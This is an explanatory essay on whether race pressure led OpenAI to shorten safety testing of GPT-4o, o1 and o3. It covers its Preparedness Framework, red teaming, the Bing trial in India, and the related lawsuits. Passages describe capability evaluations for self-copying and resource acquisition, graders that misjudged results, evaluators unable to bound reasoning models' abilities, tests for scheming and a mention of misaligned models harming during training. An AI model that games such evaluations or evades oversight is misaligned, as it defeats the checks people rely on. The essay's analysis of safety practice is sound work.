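# Did a close race make OpenAI shorten its safety tests? GPT-4o, the reasoning models and what race theory predicts

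## What does a lab test before release, and what is the dispute about race position?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory and became widely known in 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its main rivals are Google, which runs Google DeepMind; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. People in the field call such companies frontier labs because they develop the most capable general AI models of their time.

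Frontier labs test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and a rival may launch first while a lab is still testing. In May 2024, OpenAI fitted the main safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week, according to a Washington Post article republished in the Sun Journal. People who worry about rushed testing often blame competition, but they can mean different things by it. Some are thinking of a lab that fears losing its lead because rivals have caught up, while others are thinking of a lab that has fallen behind and sees no other way to catch up.

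### What labs test

A safety evaluation tests, before or after release, whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, gives illustrative examples. In one, people with doctorates in biology try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using the model as well. If those with the model do no better, it adds little to what they could have looked up. In another, the model tries to buy server space, a small step towards running without human control. A computer can run and score some of these tests by itself, but trials with human participants need recruits, a schedule and graders, so they are harder to speed up.

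In red teaming, which is less scripted, testers attack the model as a hostile user would, looking for harmful outputs and behaviour the developers did not foresee. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red teamers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks worked with early versions of GPT-4, the large model OpenAI released in 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

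These specialists were external testers, outside people or organisations that a lab lets test a model before release. Another external tester is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The lab chooses which version of the model external testers see. This is often a checkpoint, a version saved during training that may differ from the one the public gets. The lab also sets the testing window, the time testers have with the model before its release.

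A lab reports how it tested a model, and what it found, in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* first describes the model's dangers, including its ability to produce convincing but subtly false text and its greater skill at giving illicit advice, then describes the steps OpenAI took to prepare for launch. Labs write these documents about their own products. A system card can show which tests a lab ran, but it seldom shows how much the testers had to hurry, so most accounts of rushed testing come from journalists and former employees.

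Completing the tests also doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough. Aviv Ovadya, who red-teamed GPT-4, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". The Federation of American Scientists, which quotes him, adds that labs can mostly decide for themselves which risks to accept.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI tried to set rules for that judgment in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI promised to track four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, gain resources or do AI research without people. It also promised to keep looking for dangers outside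 these categories.

OpenAI rates a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological and similar threats, a low-risk model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium-risk model gives experts meaningful help. At the high level, someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate course could create a known threat with the model's help, or an expert could develop a new one. At the critical level, anyone could create a known threat with the model's help, or an expert could develop a new one comparable to the most dangerous pathogens. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to revise them.

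The levels go on a scorecard with two entries for each category. The pre-mitigation entry records what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI planned to measure it partly on versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to see the worst case it knew how to produce. The post-mitigation entry records the risk that remains with safeguards in place, such as trained refusals or access limited to trusted users. OpenAI may deploy a model only if every post-mitigation score is medium or below, and may develop it further only if every one of them is high or below.

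OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the evaluations and reports every month. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighs the evidence and sends recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI stated that its leaders can decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group has no veto. The same leaders appoint the group's members and set the launch dates.

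The framework sets no minimum testing period. OpenAI promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, and again whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind it, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. It evidently meant to spread testing over the whole of development, but a team could run every final test within a week without breaking any written rule about time. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but called it very vague in several places and warned that it relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit. OpenAI foresaw some of the danger and planned safety drills at least once a year, including stress tests against "the pressures of our business or our culture". It later reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical.

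A lab cuts corners if, to move faster, it does less safety work than its own policy or earlier practice called for. OpenAI's 2023 policy sets no number of days for testing, so the standard for testing time has to be the company's earlier practice, which here means its testing of GPT-4.

### GPT-4 as the baseline

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI says it spent six of those months fine-tuning the model with human feedback. The Financial Times reported that testing also took six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The two figures measure different activities that ran side by side, fine-tuning to change the model and testing to examine it. Neither figure measures the hours people spent on testing.

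Testing can be poor even when it lasts a long time. One member of the GPT-4 red team later recalled that the version he started with would readily help plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI afterwards showed him a "safety" version that was almost the same, and he was worried enough to approach a member of the company's board. GPT-4's testing is therefore a much weaker baseline for quality than for length.

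OpenAI had a wide lead at the time, at least over anything its rivals had published. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scores 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The best outside language model had scored 70.7%, and the best system tuned for such benchmarks had scored 75.2%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and the best outside language model 26.2%. OpenAI compiled these comparisons itself, and they exclude any unpublished models its rivals had. Despite its lead, the company cited the competitive landscape, alongside safety, as a reason to keep GPT-4's size and training method secret.

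### The test in India

Some users used an early GPT-4 long before its release in March 2023. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had quietly tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India in 2022. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, who said that some employees believed the new Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not first get approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies. He said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

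Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's version of the article still has that denial. After publication, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a small "flight", a trial on some of its users, which mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. Fortune (2023) had already reported that people in India seemed to have come across the chatbot months before its troubled public debut.

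So the central claim holds, because the company with the most reason to dispute it has confirmed it. The evidence that the board did not act is weaker. It comes mainly from Kokotajlo, though Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher at the time, also remembered people ignoring the breach. Microsoft says the joint board's procedures date from 2021 and were meant for reviewing models before their first release or downstream deployment. By that description, the trial should have gone to the board first.

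It is harder to say which company was at fault. Microsoft ran the Indian trial, and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing. If Microsoft was the one in a hurry, it was hurrying from far behind Google in web search. If OpenAI was at fault for letting the matter pass, the trial is a case of carelessness by a company far ahead of its rivals. Neither reading involves pressure from a close rival.

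### Three hypotheses about race position

Race position is whether a lab is ahead of, level with or behind its nearest rival, and by how much. According to the close-race hypothesis, labs cut more corners as the gap to their nearest rival shrinks, whether they are leading or chasing. Some formal models of technology races give this result. A few weeks saved on testing matter most when they can change who comes first. A lab that is a year ahead has time to finish its tests, and a lab that is a year behind will not win by skipping them. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, expressed a similar worry during the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership in late 2023. She said that "the push to retain dominance is leading to toxic competition", which can only describe a lab that is already in front.

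According to the lagging hypothesis, a lab cuts more corners the further behind it is. A leading lab could lose customers and its reputation after a harmful release. A lab far behind has less to lose, and may see skipping a test as its only chance to get back into the race. Other formal models and one recent experiment suggest the same pattern.

Race position may also explain little. Under the other-causes hypothesis, labs cut corners when investors press for revenue, when managers set a launch date before testing begins, or when the people who would object lack authority. Any of these can happen whether a lab is leading or trailing. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of highly advanced AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", a complaint about the company's internal priorities.

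The table gives the amount of corner-cutting to expect under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Distant leader | Narrow leader | Close second | Distant follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | little | much | much | little |
| Lagging | very little | little | some | much |
| Other causes | any amount | any amount | any amount | any amount |

The most useful case for testing the two hypotheses on OpenAI is a narrow lead, where the close-race hypothesis implies much corner-cutting and the lagging hypothesis implies little. A distant follower would distinguish them just as well, because the implications are reversed. A close second is nearly useless, since both hypotheses imply some haste. Corner-cutting by a distant leader would be evidence against both, so the Indian trial carries some weight despite its small size, if OpenAI is to blame for it. The table's entries are tendencies, so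 a single lapse in a cell marked "little" would not refute either hypothesis.

In the table, "distant follower" means a lab with no rival close ahead of it or close behind it. The definition matters when there are more than two labs, because a lab far behind the leader may still be close to another trailing lab, and the close-race hypothesis would then predict that both hurry.

### What one company's record can support

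Evidence favours a hypothesis when it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its competitors. Suppose someone gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, then learns that a narrow leader has rushed its tests. For illustration, suppose such a rush had a 60% chance under the close-race hypothesis, 20% under the lagging hypothesis and 60% under the other-causes hypothesis, because a fixed deadline was also in force. Bayes' rule then gives the hypotheses probabilities of 43%, 14% and 43%. The lagging hypothesis has lost more than half of its probability, while the other two are still equally likely.

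Studying more launches by the same company adds little evidence if the same managers, with the same habits, oversee each rushed release. As rivals close in over several years, the company also grows, safety staff leave, and automated tests replace slower ones. Any of these changes might shorten the testing window. Separating their effects from that of race position would require data from many labs whose positions shifted at different times, or an experiment that assigns positions at random.

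A rival can also cause haste by influencing the deadline. If managers choose a launch date because a competitor has an event the day after, the close race contributes to the haste through the deadline, so evidence that the deadline caused the haste is not evidence against the race's influence.

Finally, outsiders learn only of the lapses that someone discloses. If staff were content with a launch, or afraid to speak, newspapers have nothing to report, whatever the lab's position in the race. Microsoft at first denied that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, and admitted it only in June 2024.

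## What happened in the days before GPT-4o's launch?

Outsiders know far more about the testing of GPT-4o than about the Indian trial, because people close to OpenAI's safety work began talking to reporters within two months of the launch. GPT-4o takes in text, images, audio and video, and replies in text, speech or images. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, presented it in a livestream on Monday 13 May 2024. Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O, the next day.

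GPT-4o was faster than its predecessor but not much better at text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates it level with GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, on English text and code. It was better in other languages and with images and sound, and it cost developers half as much. Safety staff had some reason to expect it to pass its tests, and according to the Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished, they did expect that. GPT-4o was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, and a team running a new procedure usually needs some extra time.

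### From March to August 2024

Outside red teamers started work in early March. At first, ten tried single exchanges with early checkpoints that handled only text and audio. OpenAI then brought in 30 people to test versions with early safeguards, and later 65 to test more advanced ones. In the last phase, 65 people tried near-final versions through the iPhone app. In all, more than 100 people from 29 countries took part, and testing continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

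By April, OpenAI's Preparedness team could see that it would have little time for the final tests. A representative of the team told the Washington Post that he had discussed this with Murati and other leaders, and that they had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. OpenAI also invited employees to a launch party before testing of the model began. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the events told the Post, adding that the company had planned the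 party before knowing whether the model was safe.

The final tests took place in early May. On 13 May OpenAI released GPT-4o with text output only and held back the voice features. On 14 May it announced the departure of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had led its research on controlling very advanced AI, and Jan Leike resigned within days. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) summarised the Post's story on 12 July. OpenAI published the system card, its full account of how it had tested the model, on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

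The fallback plan would have made it easier for a tester to act on an alarming result, because the tester would only have had to argue for shipping the older version, not for cancelling the launch. But bad results could change only which version of GPT-4o the public received, not the launch date, and the plan could not help with any problem that testers confirmed after 13 May. The plan makes the party invitations look less damning, since OpenAI meant to launch some version in any case. Still, the plan and the invitations both suggest that OpenAI's leaders had settled the date before the final tests began.

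### Seven days or nine?

The Post's sources and the Preparedness representative agree that the final evaluations took place in a single week. The representative said a week was enough for them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking how it worked. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the paper. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

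Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account that October in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*. One source said the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish in time. Another called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

The two-day difference between the Post's figure and Fortune's matters little. The Post may have counted only the days on which the tests ran, and Fortune may have included time for reading the results. Counting back from the launch, a week puts the start at about 6 May and nine days puts it at about 4 May. The date the finished model arrived matters more than either figure, because the team was waiting for the model. If it arrived later than planned, both the delay and the launch date shortened the tests. Neither article gives the arrival date.

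Someone who worked 20 hours a day for nine days would have worked 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Probably few people kept that up, and the figure comes from a single source. But the staff may have made up some of the missing weeks by working longer days, so calendar time alone can be a misleading measure of how much work they did. Exhausted people are more likely to miss things, though.

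More seriously, the sources disagree about whether the team had finished testing. The representative said it had. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not completely finished or verified its tests by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe to release. Both could be right if OpenAI had run every test but had not checked all the results.

In some of OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-4o could act on its own, the automatic grader passed a few attempts that people later read and found had failed. In one, the model had started a web server as instructed but ignored the requirement to have a language model generate the answers. The grader's mistake made GPT-4o look more capable than it was. A mistake in the other direction would make a dangerous model look safe, and a team in a hurry might not catch it before launch.

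Fortune reported, citing one source, that safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for this reason, over the objections of OpenAI's commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. If this account is accurate, her refusal is better evidence of corner-cutting than the number of days spent on testing, because we can compare it with OpenAI's earlier decisions of the same kind.

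All these witnesses are anonymous. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Wall Street Journal had also reported in late September that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about insufficient testing. Fortune said that several sources had confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. But the same few unhappy employees may have spoken to more than one newspaper, so the articles can't be counted as independent confirmations. The claim about the week is better supported, because a representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed it while defending the company.

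### Which tests did the deadline squeeze?

Much of GPT-4o's testing happened before or after the hurried week. OpenAI says it ran Preparedness evaluations throughout training and then "a final sweep before model launch". It doesn't say how long the sweep took, but the sweep is almost certainly the work that the Post and Fortune described. METR also examined the model after the launch, as did Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive people.

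| Safety work | When it took place | Effect of the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | Early March to late June | No sign of compression; it went on after the launch |
| Preparedness tests during training | Spread over development | No sign of compression |
| Final Preparedness tests | About a week in early May | Squeezed |
| Safety Advisory Group's review | Just before the launch | Squeezed |
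| Tests by METR and Apollo Research | After the text-only launch | Too late to influence it |

The haste probably affected the automated tests least. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps.

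The biology tests needed human participants. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special version of GPT-4o that hadn't been trained to refuse. The need for participants may be why the team had evaluators waiting in different cities. One persuasion study could hardly have fitted into the week, because OpenAI surveyed its participants again seven days later, so OpenAI must have started it earlier or finished it after the launch. That study was about the voice features, which OpenAI hadn't yet released.

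Similarly, the red teaming that continued into June doesn't show that OpenAI released text features while still testing them, because its last phase used the new voice mode in the iPhone app. But OpenAI doesn't date the individual phases, so it's unclear how much of the red teaming of text and images came before 13 May.

GPT-4o's one week was only the last stage of its testing, but people often compare it with the six months reported for all of GPT-4's testing. Outside testers had about ten weeks with versions of GPT-4o before its launch, which is still well under half of six months. GPT-4o also closely resembled a model that OpenAI had already sold for months, and a lab may reasonably do less testing when it expects few surprises, whatever its rivals are doing. That might explain a short testing plan, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI turned down its own safety staff when they asked for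 more time.

METR later ran GPT-4o through 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it means gaming human oversight in pursuit of a goal. These outside results matched the staff's expectations. The framework, as the Post describes it, calls for outside auditors only when the risks are high enough, so OpenAI was free to leave these tests until after the launch. But OpenAI launched the model without knowing the results, so they couldn't have stopped the release.

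### Why 13 May?

According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI set its deadline largely in response to Google's plans. OpenAI knew that Google would announce many AI features at its conference and tease a powerful new model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. It scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from those announcements and prevent a narrative that Google was pulling ahead.

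OpenAI denies this. It told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness representative's account, in which the team realised in April that time would be tight and made a plan to protect the launch. If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI could have moved it to give the team more time. A date picked at random from the roughly 130 weekdays in the first half of 2024 would also have had less than a 1% chance of falling on the day before Google's conference. Companies don't pick dates at random, but it seems very likely that OpenAI chose this one with Google in mind.

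It is less clear from this whether OpenAI was ahead or behind. A company worried about a story that its rival is "pulling ahead" could be a leader defending its place or one that fears it is already slipping behind. Fortune's wording fits the first reading better, or at least a race that was nearly level. Google was about to show a model of similar ability, so OpenAI risked losing its public lead.

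Fear of falling behind doesn't by itself support the lagging hypothesis, since any company with a narrow lead has reason to feel it. If OpenAI's leaders believed in May 2024 that Google had just overtaken them, they saw OpenAI as a close second, and its haste would hardly help distinguish between the close-race and lagging hypotheses. The reporting gives no direct evidence of what they believed. Measurements of the two companies' models can show where OpenAI stood, though its managers may have seen its position differently.

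The race that shortened the tests was a race for attention, in which two companies can be almost level even when one has the stronger technology. Launching a day earlier could make a great difference to the week's headlines, even though it didn't change who had the better model. OpenAI didn't strictly need to release anything to get that attention. It showed off the voice features on 13 May without releasing them to the public, and it could have done the same with the text model for another two or three weeks. Its decision to release the text model at once suggests that it also wanted people using GPT-4o that week, or that its leaders thought the hurried tests carried little risk.

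### The dispute over persuasion

The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o, before safeguards, as low risk in cybersecurity, biological and similar threats, and autonomy. It recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion. OpenAI tested persuasion through text by comparing how far articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o, and articles by professional writers, shifted people's opinions on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the model just above the threshold for medium.

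The voice features scored lower. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. A week later, hardly any effect remained. OpenAI had set its thresholds in advance, so it could not have changed them to get the rating it wanted.

A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told others at the company that the right rating might be "high", according to the source. A high rating would have barred the release unless safeguards lowered it. The source didn't describe the researcher's test or say when it took place.

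OpenAI replied that GPT-4o was medium risk and that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests. It therefore accepts that those tests produced higher ratings and disputes only their validity. Outsiders can't decide who was right without the test or a description of the flaw. OpenAI reports only medium and low ratings in its August system card, though the higher ratings may have come later.

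OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because if a chatbot nudged many users towards a political opinion, few of them would notice or report it.

Even if OpenAI was right about the flaw, the episode counts somewhat against the hurried schedule. Two rounds of testing on the same model produced different results, and someone had to work out why. A team with only a week for everything has little time to repeat a test and resolve a discrepancy. The fallback plan couldn't help because OpenAI had already shipped the newer version when the higher rating came.

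The dispute may have arisen as much from the difficulty of evaluating persuasion as from the lack of time. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other rules, such as its terms of service. An outside AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

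### What the lawsuits allege

Families of people who died after long use of ChatGPT have made the launch part of their cases against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns their 16-year-old son, who died by suicide in April 2025. The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that chief executive Sam Altman brought the launch forward after learning of Google's plans for 14 May. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, and that investors they can't yet name pressed the company to hurry.

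Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) concerns her 24-year-old daughter, who died in July 2025. Carrier makes nearly the same allegations about the launch, and also alleges that Altman acted because he feared OpenAI was falling behind.

If OpenAI had first planned a later launch, that would be the best evidence yet that Google's conference shortened the tests, because it would show what OpenAI had intended to do without the conference. Neither the Post nor Fortune reported a later date. Carrier footnotes much of her account, but not the earlier plan or Altman's intervention. Both families make these claims, but that doesn't add much because the later complaint closely follows the earlier one. Fortune's source named Murati as the person who refused more time. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, but Fortune didn't report that.

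Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Carrier quotes a tester "involved in the process" who called the shorter testing "reckless", but her footnote cites a Financial Times article from April 2025, almost a year after the launch. The Raines say that the launch set off an exodus of safety researchers and name Sutskever first, but according to the Washington Post, he had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. The Raines also cite William Saunders, a research engineer who described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he resigned in February 2024, before the final tests of GPT-4o.

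The Raines make a better point about the kind of tests OpenAI ran. They infer from the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, that OpenAI had used single questions to test how GPT-4o handled forbidden requests. GPT-4o scored 100% on such tests in the category covering instructions for self-harm, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations of several turns. OpenAI's outside red teamers did hold longer conversations with GPT-4o before its release, but spending more days on single questions would not have exposed the weakness.

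This also limits what we can conclude from the deaths about the hurried week. The final round of tests covered catastrophic risks, which did not include emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI had noticed during early testing that some users spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, and recommended further study. A jury could find that OpenAI should have done more about emotional dependence without deciding anything about the tests for hacking or biological weapons. Even a month of Preparedness tests would probably not have reduced the problem.

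OpenAI denies causing the death in the Raine case and blames misuse of ChatGPT, in a statement that Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes from NBC News. The statement doesn't cover the launch date or the length of testing.

Carrier also draws on sworn testimony from Musk v. Altman, the spring 2026 trial in Oakland over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. According to Carrier, Murati said Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review, and Helen Toner, a former board member, said he had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without review by the deployment safety board. Carrier doesn't say which model Murati meant. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, so if Toner is right, OpenAI had already skipped a review six months before the Google deadline, which somewhat supports the other-causes hypothesis.

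None of the testimony that Carrier cites describes the week in May 2024, and the trial was unlikely to produce any. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. When Carrier sued on 11 June, at least 18 related suits were already part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise it in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

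The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If the cases reveal OpenAI's launch plans from early 2024, they could settle whether the company ever planned to release GPT-4o later.

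## How much time did testers get with o1 and o3?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long internal text called a chain of thought before it answers. Its ability depends heavily on the tools, prompts and computing time it gets, so testers may have to try many set-ups to learn what it can do.

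Because o1-preview worked in a new way, OpenAI had less reason to expect an uneventful round of tests than it had with GPT-4o.

### The launch of o1-preview

Kahn and colleagues reported in Fortune that many OpenAI employees thought o1 wasn't ready. One source told them that some staff found the model too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. By this account, Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as its training had finished, and he overruled many of the teams that reported to Murati. The source said he was largely trying to prove to investors in a new funding round that OpenAI still had more capable models than its competitors.

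OpenAI's post-training team, which refines a trained model to make it more helpful and safer, normally finishes before a launch. It was still refining o1 when the article appeared on 1 October, nearly three weeks after the release. But OpenAI had released only a less capable preview and a small version for maths and coding, so the team may have been working on the full o1, which came out in December. Some of the objections were also about quality rather than safety. Many of Murati's teams felt that nobody had really shaped o1 into a product.

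Two members of the board's safety committee defended the launch: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that it "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. They could presumably see test results that reporters couldn't, but they also help to run the company they were defending. In the remarks that Kahn and colleagues printed, neither man denied that staff had objected or that Altman had overruled the staff.

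OpenAI chose the GPT-4o launch date largely because of Google's conference, but the article mentions no rival event behind the timing of o1's launch. The pressure on o1 came from the funding round. Competition may still have played a part, because Altman reportedly wanted to convince investors that OpenAI was ahead, and he would have had less need to do so if its lead had been obvious. But a company far behind also has to impress investors, and the claim about his motive comes from one anonymous person.

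We know more about how long the outside testing took. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, quotes the dates from METR's report. METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing both on 9 September, so it had six days with o1-preview. METR found that the models did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

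Safety testers need that upper bound because a low score can mean either that a model can't do a task or that the testers haven't yet found how to get its best work out of it. METR runs models inside a scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and take many steps in a row. Small changes to the scaffold raised the o1 models' scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR stopped, so it couldn't tell how much higher the scores would have gone with more time. In this case the shortage of time weakened the result itself, which is harder to show for the hurried week of testing for GPT-4o.

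### What the Financial Times reported about o3

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that it had become shorter and less thorough. Cristina Criddle's article appeared on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces most of it. OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months in the past, and some o3 testers had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

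Criddle compared this with GPT-4's six months. A person who had tested that model told her that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. If testers in 2022 had been given only six days, as METR was with o1-preview, they would not have found those capabilities before the launch. But GPT-4's testers spent part of their time working out how to test such a model. By 2025 outside groups had ready-made sets of tasks and some experience, so they might have found the same dangers in less than two months.

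Chivers (2025), in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and The Decoder soon summarised Criddle's story. All three articles rely on Criddle's eight sources and add none of their own.

Criddle's sources blamed "competitive pressures", and the rivals she named were Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company. According to Criddle, OpenAI wanted to "retain its competitive edge", which suggests it was ahead and meant to stay there. But we can't tell from a list of rivals how close any of them was. Her sources also didn't connect o3's release date to anything a particular rival was about to do, whereas Fortune's sources had done so for GPT-4o.

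### Which version did they test?

Some complaints in Criddle's article were about which version of the model testers saw. OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former technical employee called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day, outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI ran its own tests throughout training and a final round on the launch candidates. It therefore tested something very close to the released models, but that final round was automated.

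Two versions of a model can behave very differently. OpenAI trained "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini not to refuse requests. These scored above 20% in every category of a test on creating biological threats, while the launch candidates consistently refused all the steps that involved operational planning. OpenAI produced that difference on purpose, so it doesn't show that the checkpoints given to METR were misleading, but it is a reason for an outside tester to want more than the company's word that two versions are identical.

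There is also a good case for testing checkpoints. If testers had to wait for the finished model, every extra day of testing would delay the launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training. It quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argues that a badly misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before release. By this argument, a lab should let outsiders test both early versions and the final one.

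The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious. OpenAI had promised in its 2023 framework to test fine-tuned versions of its models. For biological threats, that would mean collecting specialised data on subjects such as virology and training the model on it. Criddle reported that OpenAI had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. According to The Decoder, the only fine-tuned result in o3-mini's safety report came from GPT-4o.

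The lack of published fine-tuning tests is better evidence of corner-cutting than the short testing window, because OpenAI's written policy included fine-tuning but not a number of days. OpenAI may have run tests it didn't publish. It told Criddle that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident its methods were the best it could manage. People familiar with such tests told her the work is expensive because it requires outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power. It also takes time, which would have been scarce in a close race.

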